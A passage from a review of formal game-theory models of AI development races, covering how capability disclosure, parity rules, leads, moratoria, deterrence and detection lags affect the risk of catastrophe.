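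In this illustration, knowing a rival's capability makes only a modest difference in either direction, about five percentage points at m = 4 and at m = 10. Decisiveness matters more. The difference between knowing nothing and knowing one's own capability also matters more, but a state can hardly choose not to know how capable it is.

### The two effects of disclosure

When states disclose their capabilities, those that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety to win. When decisiveness is high, the harm to close pairs outweighs the benefit to distant ones. When decisiveness is low, the benefit is larger because cutting corners gains little even against a close rival.

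The risk depends strongly on the gap, and the averages don't show this. Solving the conditions for public information at m = 10 and η = 0.9 gives the following figures.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader wins | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 90% | 9% |

Nearly all the extra safety at large gaps comes from the leader. At this level of enmity, the laggard's safety barely changes, but its recklessness matters less because it seldom wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead describe the benefit of public information as stopping weak laggards from cutting corners. The laggard does become careful when there is less enmity. At η = 0.5 and unlimited decisiveness, a laggard that trails by 0.5 chooses s = 0.5, and the leader chooses full safety.

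In this model, a visible lead reduces danger mainly by letting the leader relax. It doesn't deter the laggard, who keeps racing. Models whose main variable is the size of the gap, such as *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine the laggard's behavior more closely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American leaders saw how close the race was, revived a delayed satellite project and launched their own satellite four months later. Soviet leaders also boasted about their long-range missiles but never backed up the claim. The United States believed it was behind and built rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The paper has four cases, one for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information. Because they were chosen as illustrations, they show how the mechanism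 might look in practice but can't test it.

### What this implies for a parity rule

Neither paper examines a parity rule, so the following is an inference from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with μ kept at 1.44 and η at 0.9.

A parity rule works only if developers can tell that they are equally capable, but public information does the most harm when they are equal, because it gives both sides a stronger reason to cut corners. At m = 10, two equally capable states face a 58 per cent risk of disaster under private information, averaged over all levels of capability. If they learn that they are equal, the risk rises to 78 per cent. A rule that brings disclosure and then fails could therefore leave them worse off than secrecy would have.

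Suppose the rule applies to capability gaps below 0.2. At m = 10, it covers 26 per cent of all pairs, but those pairs account for 38 per cent of the disasters that would happen under public information. If obeying the rule prevents a disaster, disclosure with the rule is safer than secrecy once each covered pair has more than about a 25 per cent chance of obeying it. That threshold is low, but the calculation assumes that nobody else builds the technology in the meantime and that the developers don't resume the race later.

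Parity is less of a problem when decisiveness is low. At m = 4, the risk for equally capable states is about 44 per cent with or without disclosure. At m = 2.2 or lower, they choose full safety even when they know they are equal, so a parity rule would only prevent a safe race.

It is harder to say whether a state would obey, because the model has no option to stand down. Suppose one of two equally capable states can leave the race before either chooses its level of safety, and its rival can see it leave. The rival then has no competitor, so it chooses full safety and gets 1, while the state that left gets 1 − η = 0.1. If both race, each gets (2 − η)/(mη), which is 0.12 at m = 10, so leaving while the rival stays is only slightly worse than racing. Above m = 12.2 leaving is better, because a race between equals is so dangerous that even a hated rival's safe victory is preferable.

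In that range, the game is chicken, and again nothing indicates which state should yield. If they tossed a coin and the loser really stayed out, each state's expected payoff would be 0.55, more than four times what it gets from racing at m = 10. But the loser would get only 0.1 by staying out, and at m = 10 it could do slightly better by racing.

A parity rule requires both sides to stand down, but the model assigns no value to a world in which nobody builds the technology. If that world is worth more than 0.12 on a scale from 0 (disaster) to 1 (a safe win), both states prefer mutual restraint to racing at m = 10. Each would still get 1 by racing alone, so the temptation to break the rule remains. A lone developer could also reassure itself and others that it would proceed with full safety.

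Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a commitment that lowers enmity and leaves every firm in the race. Under a windfall clause, whoever develops transformative AI gives a fixed share of the profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. If the share is half and firms regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their formula multiplies enmity (η) by 0.625. With η initially at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead would then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48.

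In the version of the race where the best performer always wins, Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the clause after learning each other's capabilities. A parity rule lacks this advantage. But in their model the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by the remaining enmity, so at exact parity it is zero unless the clause removes all the enmity.

### How much depends on the assumptions

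Emery-Xu and colleagues limit the race to two states. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, and show that adding teams under public information always raises the risk unless it is already at its maximum. With η = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent. Under private information, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 33 to 67 per cent. If μ is large, however, extra teams can make the race safer under private information because they make a weak winner less likely.

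More teams also make parity at the top more common. With μ = 1.44, the two most capable teams are within 0.2 of each other in 26 per cent of races between two teams and 53 per cent of races between five, so a parity rule would apply about twice as often with five. More teams would also have to stand down, because if only the top two did, the third-ranked team could win.

Developers in these models move only once, so they can't use information about each other to respond to a rival that cuts corners, retaliate in a later round or make an agreement that depends on observed behaviour. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that public knowledge might play a different role if agreements were possible, because states could then base their choices on what others do. The case for disclosure would then be stronger than their results suggest, provided developers discover violations soon enough. That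 condition is the subject of models with late detection.

Capability is also fixed before the race begins. A state can't invest to gain a lead, choose what to reveal, or stay out of the race. In reality, a developer that is far ahead has a reason to show it and one that is behind has a reason to keep quiet, so rivals may learn something even from silence. Decisiveness may also rise during the race as the technology matures, as it did with the atomic bomb. Openness could then be safe early on but harmful near the end, when developers can no longer take back what they have disclosed.

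A state that knows only its own capability bases its expectations of its rival on the assumed distribution of capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw the two capabilities independently from a uniform distribution, so a strong state knows that most possible rivals are weaker. AI developers that buy similar chips and read the same research may have more similar capabilities than independent draws would produce. Each would then expect a close race even without disclosure.

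When μ is lowered to 0.5, with η = 0.9 and unlimited decisiveness, the risk is 82 per cent under private information and 81 per cent under public information. Secrecy protects states only if they think their rival is probably far from them in capability. If everyone already believes that the leading developers are about equal, hiding the exact gap does little good, and a parity rule does less harm by revealing it.

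Both papers also treat a disaster as equally bad for everyone. Bova and colleagues point out that this fits a catastrophe that destroys all the value of the technology or leads to a complete ban on it. If an accident instead mainly harms the developer responsible, so that a rival's disaster leaves a state with 0.5 rather than 0, losing to a reckless rival is less bad. At m = 10 and η = 0.9, equally capable states then choose s = 0.5 under public information, up from 0.22.

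Safety falls if the disaster is milder for everyone. When a disaster leaves both sides with 0.5, equally capable states choose s = 0.11. Emery-Xu and colleagues show more generally that expected safety rises or stays the same as disasters become more harmful on average. They add that a state that cares a great deal about avoiding disaster will still cut safety when it faces a rival that doesn't. Different beliefs about the danger could have a similar effect, so two equally capable developers might choose different levels of safety.

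The basic model also counts only the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the loser's system a share of the total risk, up to one half, and find that the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions, because each state now receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. With no information, m = 10 and equal shares, the risk rises from 11 to 51 per cent. This variant seems closer to AI, where several companies deploy powerful systems at about the same time. It also weakens the argument that a large visible lead is safe, since the leader's caution no longer makes up for a laggard's recklessness.

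In the working paper that preceded the article, Emery-Xu and colleagues named two further restrictions of their model, in which every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount and developers know what their safety work achieves. Even close rivals might keep the first precautions if these slow them less than the last ones. If developers are unsure whether safety research works, those who dislike risk will invest less in it, and the race becomes more dangerous regardless of what they know about each other.

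## Models of leads: when being ahead deters a rival

In the one-shot models, a laggard decides only how much safety to give up. Superiority can deter a laggard only if the laggard can also quit the race. Economists have studied the option to quit since the 1980s in models of patent races, where firms spend money on research and the first to reach an invention takes the whole reward.

### Patent races

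In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed that even a small visible lead can make the follower quit. In a simple example, a prize worth 20 goes to the first of two firms to complete ten steps. In each period, a firm can walk (one step, at a cost of 1) or run (two steps, at a cost of 3). One firm is a step ahead, and each sees the other's pace at once. If the follower runs, the leader runs too, since running the whole way costs 15, less than the prize is worth. The follower can never catch up and would lose whatever it spent, so it quits, and the leader walks the rest of the way.

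The race resumes if the leader sees its rival's progress late. A follower that runs unseen for one period draws level, and after two periods it is ahead. A lead therefore deters a rival only if it is larger than the ground the rival can make up before the leader reacts. The race also resumes if the follower can leapfrog the leader, overtaking it in one jump. A project with a 25 per cent chance of winning the race outright is worth up to 5 to a follower nine steps behind.

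Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), model a race in which luck affects progress and firms choose how hard to work. The leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Gaining a step may end the contest for the leader, but it often only brings the follower level, where both must work hard to win. In later work, too, a large gap discourages the follower. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) for competitors who give up when they learn that they are far behind.

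This supports the idea that being ahead deters rivals, but the simplest patent-race models leave out two features of AI. A developer that is behind can deploy a dangerous system early, and it can earn money from AI that falls well short of the final prize.

### When the laggard can gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study the first of these features in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Each of two states has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which both can see. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3, it can deploy the technology without danger. Below that, it can wait or deploy and risk a disaster for both sides. The most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and a version one level weaker does so with a smaller probability, δ₁. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity.

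Let v be the chance that one attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If both states are at level 2 and wait, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2. If a state instead makes one attempt with level-1 technology, its expected payoff is −δ₁ − (1 − v)e/2. Waiting is at least as good if ev is no more than 2δ₁.

A laggard at level 1 that is almost certain to lose by waiting can expect a payoff of about −e if it waits. An attempt at the limit of its knowledge is worth about −δ₀ − (1 − v)e, so it makes the attempt once ev exceeds roughly δ₀. The table gives the model's risk that the race ends in disaster, using v = 0.13 and the values behind the main illustration in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level each period).

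| Enmity e | What the laggard does | Disaster risk, one state ahead | Disaster risk, both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | Waits until it catches up | 7% | 7% |
| 0.95 | Deploys at once | 44% | 7% |

In the middle row, the lead deters the laggard, but the risk is only 0.03 percentage points lower than in a tie because the leader itself deploys early. In the last row, the lead provokes the laggard into gambling, and the race is about six times as dangerous as a tie. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude that a gap is safer than a tie when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, and more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

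States in this model can wait for safer technology, and a state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of winning by waiting. This is why the result seems to contradict the one-shot models, in which parity is the most dangerous position. In the tie, the laggard has also moved up to level 2, so it knows more than it did in the gap. The result therefore supports letting a laggard learn, but it gives no reason to think that a leader would make the race safer by falling back to the laggard's level.

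Safety research can undo deterrence too. In an example with enmity of 0.3, a laggard may stay out as long as the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Once researchers reduce the chance below that level, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Safety research can therefore increase the total risk unless it makes the technology much safer. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in the model.

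No state in the model pays for research, so a laggard never drops out to save money. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect that a race would be quite different if laggards did give up, with effort and corner-cutting peaking around the point where the laggard is about to quit. If so, a leader trying to deter a rival with its lead would first have to pass through the most dangerous part of the race.

### Paying the laggard to stay out

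Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, add the second missing feature, that AI is useful long before anyone wins. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In the model, two states can do research at a cost of 1 per period. Each discovery brings in α per period from then on if only one state has it, or α/2 for each state if both do. Any new discovery by the leader may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. Research also causes accidents that harm both states.

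In one of the paper's examples, no lead is large enough to deter a laggard, which will continue its research even if it has no hope of winning. In this example, α is 0.9, research succeeds in 40 per cent of periods, and a state values income in the next period at 95 per cent of income now. Accidents from a state's research cost each side 0.25 per period on average. Rediscovering something the leader already knows brings the laggard 0.45 per period, worth 8.55 in total. A period of research therefore returns 0.4 × 8.55 = 3.42 on average and costs 1.25. The laggard would quit only if α were below about 0.33.

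The leader can still offer a bargain: it hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and in return the laggard does no research. If either side breaks the deal, the race starts again. In the example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. When the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and when it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries.

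A leader that is far ahead breaks the agreement because it gains more than it loses. By withholding one discovery, it keeps income worth 8.55. The race that follows brings more accidents and lets the laggard make its own discoveries, but when the laggard can't catch up, these losses come to only about 6.4. A leader with a less secure lead also risks losing the race, so it keeps the agreement.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when the stakes of transformative AI are high and the income from ordinary AI is in a middle range. If that income is low, a large enough gap prevents a race, as in the patent models, but if it is too high, no gap does. Higher stakes can make the bargain possible. In the example, the bargain works at one size of gap when the loser suffers a lasting loss of 4 per period. When the loss is 1, it works at none, because the leader has too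 little to fear from a race.

Sharing technology can keep a laggard out of the race when cash payments would fail. If the leader pays cash, its advantage grows until it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this will race while it still can. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still credibly threaten to re-enter the race.

The bargain does not need perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret until an accident exposes the research or the laggard starts to use what it has found. It still gains nothing from cheating if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are harmful enough. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new may run out of discoveries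 to share and appear to be cheating. Each extension hides only one side's work, and shows only that a bargain can survive under some conditions.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that were close to being able to build a bomb objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the Goldilocks effect, since those countries were close enough to be a threat but not so close that they preferred to continue towards a bomb. But the historical evidence is mixed. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Swango rejects the idea that the treaty was such a bargain, and that some studies found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

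Both models of risky races come from 2022 drafts marked as preliminary. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) labels the bargaining paper a journal article in its list *International institutions and agreements* but doesn't name the journal.

### When a leader can afford to pause

A large lead might also restrain the leader. In the May 2026 moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is ahead of a pausing rival prefers to pause as well if

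C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1.

- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- s is the chance that a system built by racing stays under control. The model sets it at 0.85. In the term e^(−B), the letter e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and has nothing to do with enmity.
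- B is the boost from racing against a rival that has paused. It equals (1 − s) divided by technological uncertainty.
- P_lose is the leader's chance of losing if both states make the same choice.

The product on the right measures the temptation to race, which grows with the value of winning, the speed gained by racing and the danger of losing. With W = 0.6, s = 0.85 and B = 1, the first two factors multiply to 2.53. At parity, the leader's chance of losing, P_lose, is 0.5, and it pauses if C, the cost of catastrophe, is at least 0.26. If P_lose is 0.3, the right-hand side is −0.24, so the leader pauses even if C is zero. It would probably win anyway, and racing would only put that win at risk.

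But this condition assumes that the rival has paused. Roussel and colleagues give separate conditions for a rival that races and for the laggard. With the same values, these conditions require the following costs of catastrophe.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state at parity | C ≥ 0.26 | C ≥ 1.92 |
| Leader with a 30% chance of losing | Any C | C ≥ 0.75 |
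| Laggard with a 30% chance of winning | C ≥ 0.77 | C ≥ 3.09 |

At parity, a joint pause is possible from C = 0.26, but a joint race remains an equilibrium until 1.92, so the two states need to trust each other. With the lead, a joint pause is impossible below 0.77 because the laggard would race. Above 0.77, a joint pause is the only equilibrium, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. The lead therefore makes a moratorium harder to reach when states are only slightly afraid of catastrophe, and easier when they are more afraid.

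The model's results depend a good deal on what a pause means. In the formulas, when both states pause, one of them still wins by building superintelligence with perfect safety, so a joint pause at parity is worth 0.7 to each. A moratorium that stopped development would have no winner. If it were worth 0.5 to each state, and a state that raced alone were sure to build superintelligence first, a state would keep to the pause only if C were at least 2.33, compared with 0.26 in the model. The leader would also lose its special reason to pause, since it could no longer expect to win by pausing.

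Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the capability gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but they have not modelled this.

### When superiority provokes an attack

In all these models, a laggard can only race, wait, bargain or quit. A state that fears domination may instead try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a deterrence proposal on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, no state would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to disable the project, by sabotage at first and by military force as a last resort.

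The proposal reverses deterrence by superiority, because the threat restrains whoever is ahead. The rival also has to choose an engagement threshold, which is the largest lead it will tolerate before it acts.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it could gain time for safety work, but they doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to build the same systems without large, conspicuous data centres, so there will be less to threaten. Leading projects may also become so secure that sabotage stops working. That would leave only military force, which a state might use against a project it had misjudged.

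Deterrence of this kind also requires every important government to believe in it. A state that doesn't expect an attack won't hold back, and one that sees no great danger in a rival's lead has no reason to threaten one. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, but AI capabilities change faster than nuclear weapons, so governments would have to keep agreeing on which capabilities would provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing also risks nuclear escalation, and they don't claim to know which risk is greater.

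They also question whether a lead would bring dominance. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, they suggest, but not one at level 29. Theft of models and the relative ease of catching up would make the larger lead hard to keep. Yet at one stage of their argument, they assign each state a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by racing if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back, and loses nothing by racing even if it is certain. Their case against racing therefore relies on deterrence and cooperation to change what the rival does.

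A lead can provoke an attack even if it isn't decisive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, and that even a state with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade one. Karl Mueller is concerned that leaders may attack if they believe a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them, even if that power is a fantasy.

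Mueller writes that a leader can avert such an attack by protecting its projects so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival by being transparent and sharing technology. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance is closest to a parity rule, because the leader defends itself partly through restraint.

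### Signals of restraint

A leader that wants to reassure its rivals has to convince them that it won't misuse its superiority later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if it were on course to gain overwhelming power from AI. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could. It could still keep its lead and continue to develop AI, so this commitment is much weaker than agreeing not to compete with equally capable rivals.

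They start with costly signals, which work on the same principle as the gazelle's leap. Here, however, such signals don't help a rival tell a restrained leader from an aggressive one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 3 to any leader, and that an aggressive leader expects a further 5 from dominating its rivals later. Both kinds would give up 2 now to appear restrained. If the signal meant giving up 4, only the aggressive leader would send it.

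Patell and Guest find the same fault in costs that a leader will have to pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. A promise is more effective if the leader would lose a lot by breaking it. In the example, an aggressive leader keeps its word only if that loss is more than 5. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, since a dominant state would depend less on what others think and its own voters might not object. A deposit that the leader forfeits if it breaks the promise could work better, but there is little precedent for one on this scale.

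Two problems affect all these signals. Powerful AI could make a country so rich that a deposit that looks enormous today becomes trivial (Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem). Governments and the people in them also change, so a sincere promise by one president is little evidence of what the next will do.

Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure that they face a threat. Consider a rival that would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. If it is certain that the leader will gain the power to destroy it, the leader has to bring the perceived chance of misuse below 10 per cent. If the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such power is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the leader will get it if so, the leader only has to bring the perceived chance of misuse below 40 per cent. Several weak signals together might achieve that. However, the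 same doubts would weaken deterrence by superiority, because a rival that isn't convinced the leader will become dominant has less reason to quit.

The strongest signal would be a guarantee that the leader's AI systems could not or would not help destroy another country. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and see serious technical obstacles. Developers can't yet reliably make AI systems refuse harmful requests, and a system that only does research might still invent something that others could turn into a weapon. Each system would also have to pass the restriction on to the systems it helps build. Even if the guarantee held for every known system, rivals would need to know that there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the leader's territory.

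## Models of slowing down when rivals' progress is seen late

Restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it, whether it is a leader's promise or a pause between equals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask how far two firms would go without an agreement if each can find out when the other has stopped. Unlike the patent races in the 1983 paper Fudenberg co-wrote, this race has no finishing line, and research endangers both firms.

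### When each firm sees the other stop at once

The two firms start with equal technology. Each firm's technology grows by one unit per unit of time until the firm stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. So while both are racing, their technology stays equal, and both know it. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

Research may also cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives, so a hazard of 0.10 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster per unit of time. It depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it falls to zero once both firms have stopped developing technology, because the danger comes from development, not use.

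Suppose a firm's profit grows at a continuous rate of 20 per cent for each unit of its own progress and shrinks by 10 per cent for each unit of its rival's. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.02 per unit. If its rival has already stopped, the firm continues until the hazard reduces expected profit as fast as further progress raises it. This happens at the level t where 0.20 = 0.02t, so the firm stops at t = 10.

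This also limits how far both firms will go together. Suppose they reach 10 and one of them stops. The other sees this at once and stops too, since going further wouldn't be worth the danger even against a rival that has stopped. The first firm can therefore stop without falling behind. Continuing together would be worse for it than continuing alone, because the danger would be the same and its rival would be stronger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes either firm past this point.

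The lower bound comes from the last firm to stop. In the model, a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to continue, so the last firm goes at least as far as a monopolist whose rival stays at its starting point. In this example the monopolist also stops at 10, because the 20 per cent growth rate doesn't depend on the rival. Both bounds are 10, so the firms stop there unless a disaster happens first.

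The lower and upper bounds differ when a firm's share of the market depends on its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, shares follow the same curve as the chance of winning in the worked example at the start. The total prize grows by 30 per cent per unit of a firm's own technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by 40 per cent per unit. Both bounds are 1.0 if the firms always split the market evenly, but the lower bound is 1.9 and the upper bound 3.5 if decisiveness is 1. Stronger rivalry thus prolongs the race even when no progress is hidden.

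Competition also takes firms further than they would like to go. In the first example, if both firms could commit to the same stopping point, they would choose 5, because each would weigh the hazard against its net profit growth of 20 − 10 = 10 per cent. The risk of a disaster on the way is 22 per cent for a race to 5 and 63 per cent for a race to 10. But a firm that saw its rival stop at 5 would carry on to 10, so a promise to stop at 5 would need enforcement.

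These firms race when they are equally capable and stop when the danger reaches a certain level. This resembles a threshold policy more than a parity rule, but it works only because each firm can count on the other to follow.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag. A firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and it doesn't learn when the rival stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing. During the delay, the rival's progress reduces the profit of the firm that stopped first, and the danger of disaster continues.

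They study this with a constant hazard high enough that each firm wants to stop immediately if the other does. In their numerical example, the hazard is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 per cent per unit, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 per cent, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the value of each course of events in multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time.

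| Course of events | Average lag of 2 | Average lag of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races until it finds out | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival races until it finds out | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Let λ be the hazard, r the discount rate, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Stopping first is better than racing forever if the average lag is shorter than

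(λ − α + β) / (rα).

In the example, the threshold lag is 15 units of time. If the lag is longer, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although there may also be equilibria in which the firms stop. If the lag is shorter, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

A lag of 15 is very long here, since a race lasts only 1 unit on average before disaster. The rival would hear about the stop in time in only one case out of 16, but stopping is still worthwhile because the alternative is almost certain disaster. With milder parameters (λ = 0.25, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and r = 0.15), the longest workable lag is 5, and the rival has to hear in time in at least 44 per cent of cases. Firms can therefore tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous.

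Even with a short lag, the firms may go past the point where they would have stopped with instant news. Each does better by stopping second (5.5 instead of 3.2 at a lag of 2), so each waits for the other to stop. But waiting is dangerous for both, and the advantage of stopping second shrinks as news speeds up. In the example, when news is fast, waiting for about one detection lag cancels the whole advantage.

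Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag. Their bound is loose, since with an average lag of 0.01 it only limits the overshoot in this example to 0.18. The proof also assumes that the hazard has an upper limit, so it doesn't cover the earlier case in which the hazard rises without limit.

### Trust in a rival's rationality

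So far, each firm knows that the other is rational and will stop when stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that some firms never stop, and that a firm can't tell which kind its rival is. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

Two rational firms can both stop at an expected moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. In the first case, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. At a lag of 2, stopping on schedule is better than waiting for proof by 4.5 if the rival is rational (10 instead of 5.5) and worse by 0.4 if the rival never stops. It is therefore worthwhile if the firm thinks there is at least a 9 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Against a rational rival, stopping first is better than racing forever by only 2.1, so that chance must be at least 17 per cent.

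These two figures divide trust into three zones:

- Below 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above 17 per cent, the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. At 50 per cent trust the limit is 4 per cent.

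That last limit applies only when both firms are rational. In this model, an irrational firm never stops, which makes disaster certain. This happens in 75 per cent of cases if each firm has a 50 per cent chance of being rational, and in 19 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance.

Faster detection makes it easier to go first, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also weakens the incentive to stop on schedule, because there is less to lose by waiting for proof. When the detection lag falls from 2 to 0.5, the trust required to go first drops from 17 to 8 per cent, but the trust required to stop on schedule rises from 9 to 18 per cent.

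Suppose trust is 10 per cent. If the lag is longer than about 1.5, both firms can stop on schedule. If it is between 0.8 and 1.5, each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped, but detection is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.8, stopping first becomes worthwhile and stopping is possible again, but the risk falls only gradually. The probability that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 59 per cent at a lag of 0.5, and 20 per cent with instant detection. An inspection scheme that only partly shortens the lag could therefore undo a pause that two wary firms would otherwise have kept.

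Firms need so little trust in the example only because racing is so deadly. A firm that sees less danger needs much more trust in its rival before it will stop. With the milder numbers and a lag of 2, a firm needs 57 per cent trust to stop first, and instant detection lowers this only to 29 per cent.

The results also depend on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider technology that stays dangerous after research ends. A firm then compares its profit growth with the growth of the hazard, because it faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops. If the hazard grows by 10 per cent per unit and profit by 20 per cent, the firm never meets their stopping condition, however high the hazard gets. They call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

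### Adjusting speed instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that, like real developers, can slow down, pause and start again. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety level, which represents alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below this level. The hazard is positive when that firm is above it, and continues during a pause until safety catches up.

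Pacing means advancing at rate g so that capability and safety rise together. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy specifies a firm's action in every position, including those where the firms have already advanced too far.

| Position | Action |
|---|---|
| Behind the rival | Race |
| Ahead of the rival | Race to a chosen distance above the safety level (possibly zero), then wait for safety or the rival to catch up |
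| Level with the rival, below the safety level | Race |
| Level with the rival, at the safety level | Advance at the rate g |
| Level with the rival, a little above the safety level | Pause |
| Level with the rival, far above the safety level | Race |

Of the formal models, this one comes closest to a parity rule, because firms that are level hold back while a firm that is behind doesn't. Level firms hold back only if they are also at the safety level or a little above it. The strategy is the reverse of deterrence by superiority, because a leader gives up its lead so that its rival can catch up and the two can proceed safely together. If the leader is too far above the safety level, however, it races and keeps its lead.

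Fudenberg and Koh use the same α and β as before. Take α = 0.2, β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.15, with a constant hazard above the safety level. When both firms slow from racing to pacing, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)α from its own slower progress and gets back (1 − g)β because its rival is slower too. In return, both avoid the hazard. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if

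hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

which is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the hazard is lower, joint pacing can't last. A firm that races alone faces exactly the same danger as in a joint race, since it sets the pace either way, and it earns at least as much profit because its rival is no further ahead than it would otherwise be.

If each firm sees the other's capability immediately, a hazard of 0.05 or more makes the pacing strategy an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 0.10, so firms may still race. A leader that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − g)α, and if its rival always races, the leader is safer only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small advantage gets a payoff of 0.3396 by pacing until such a rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start.

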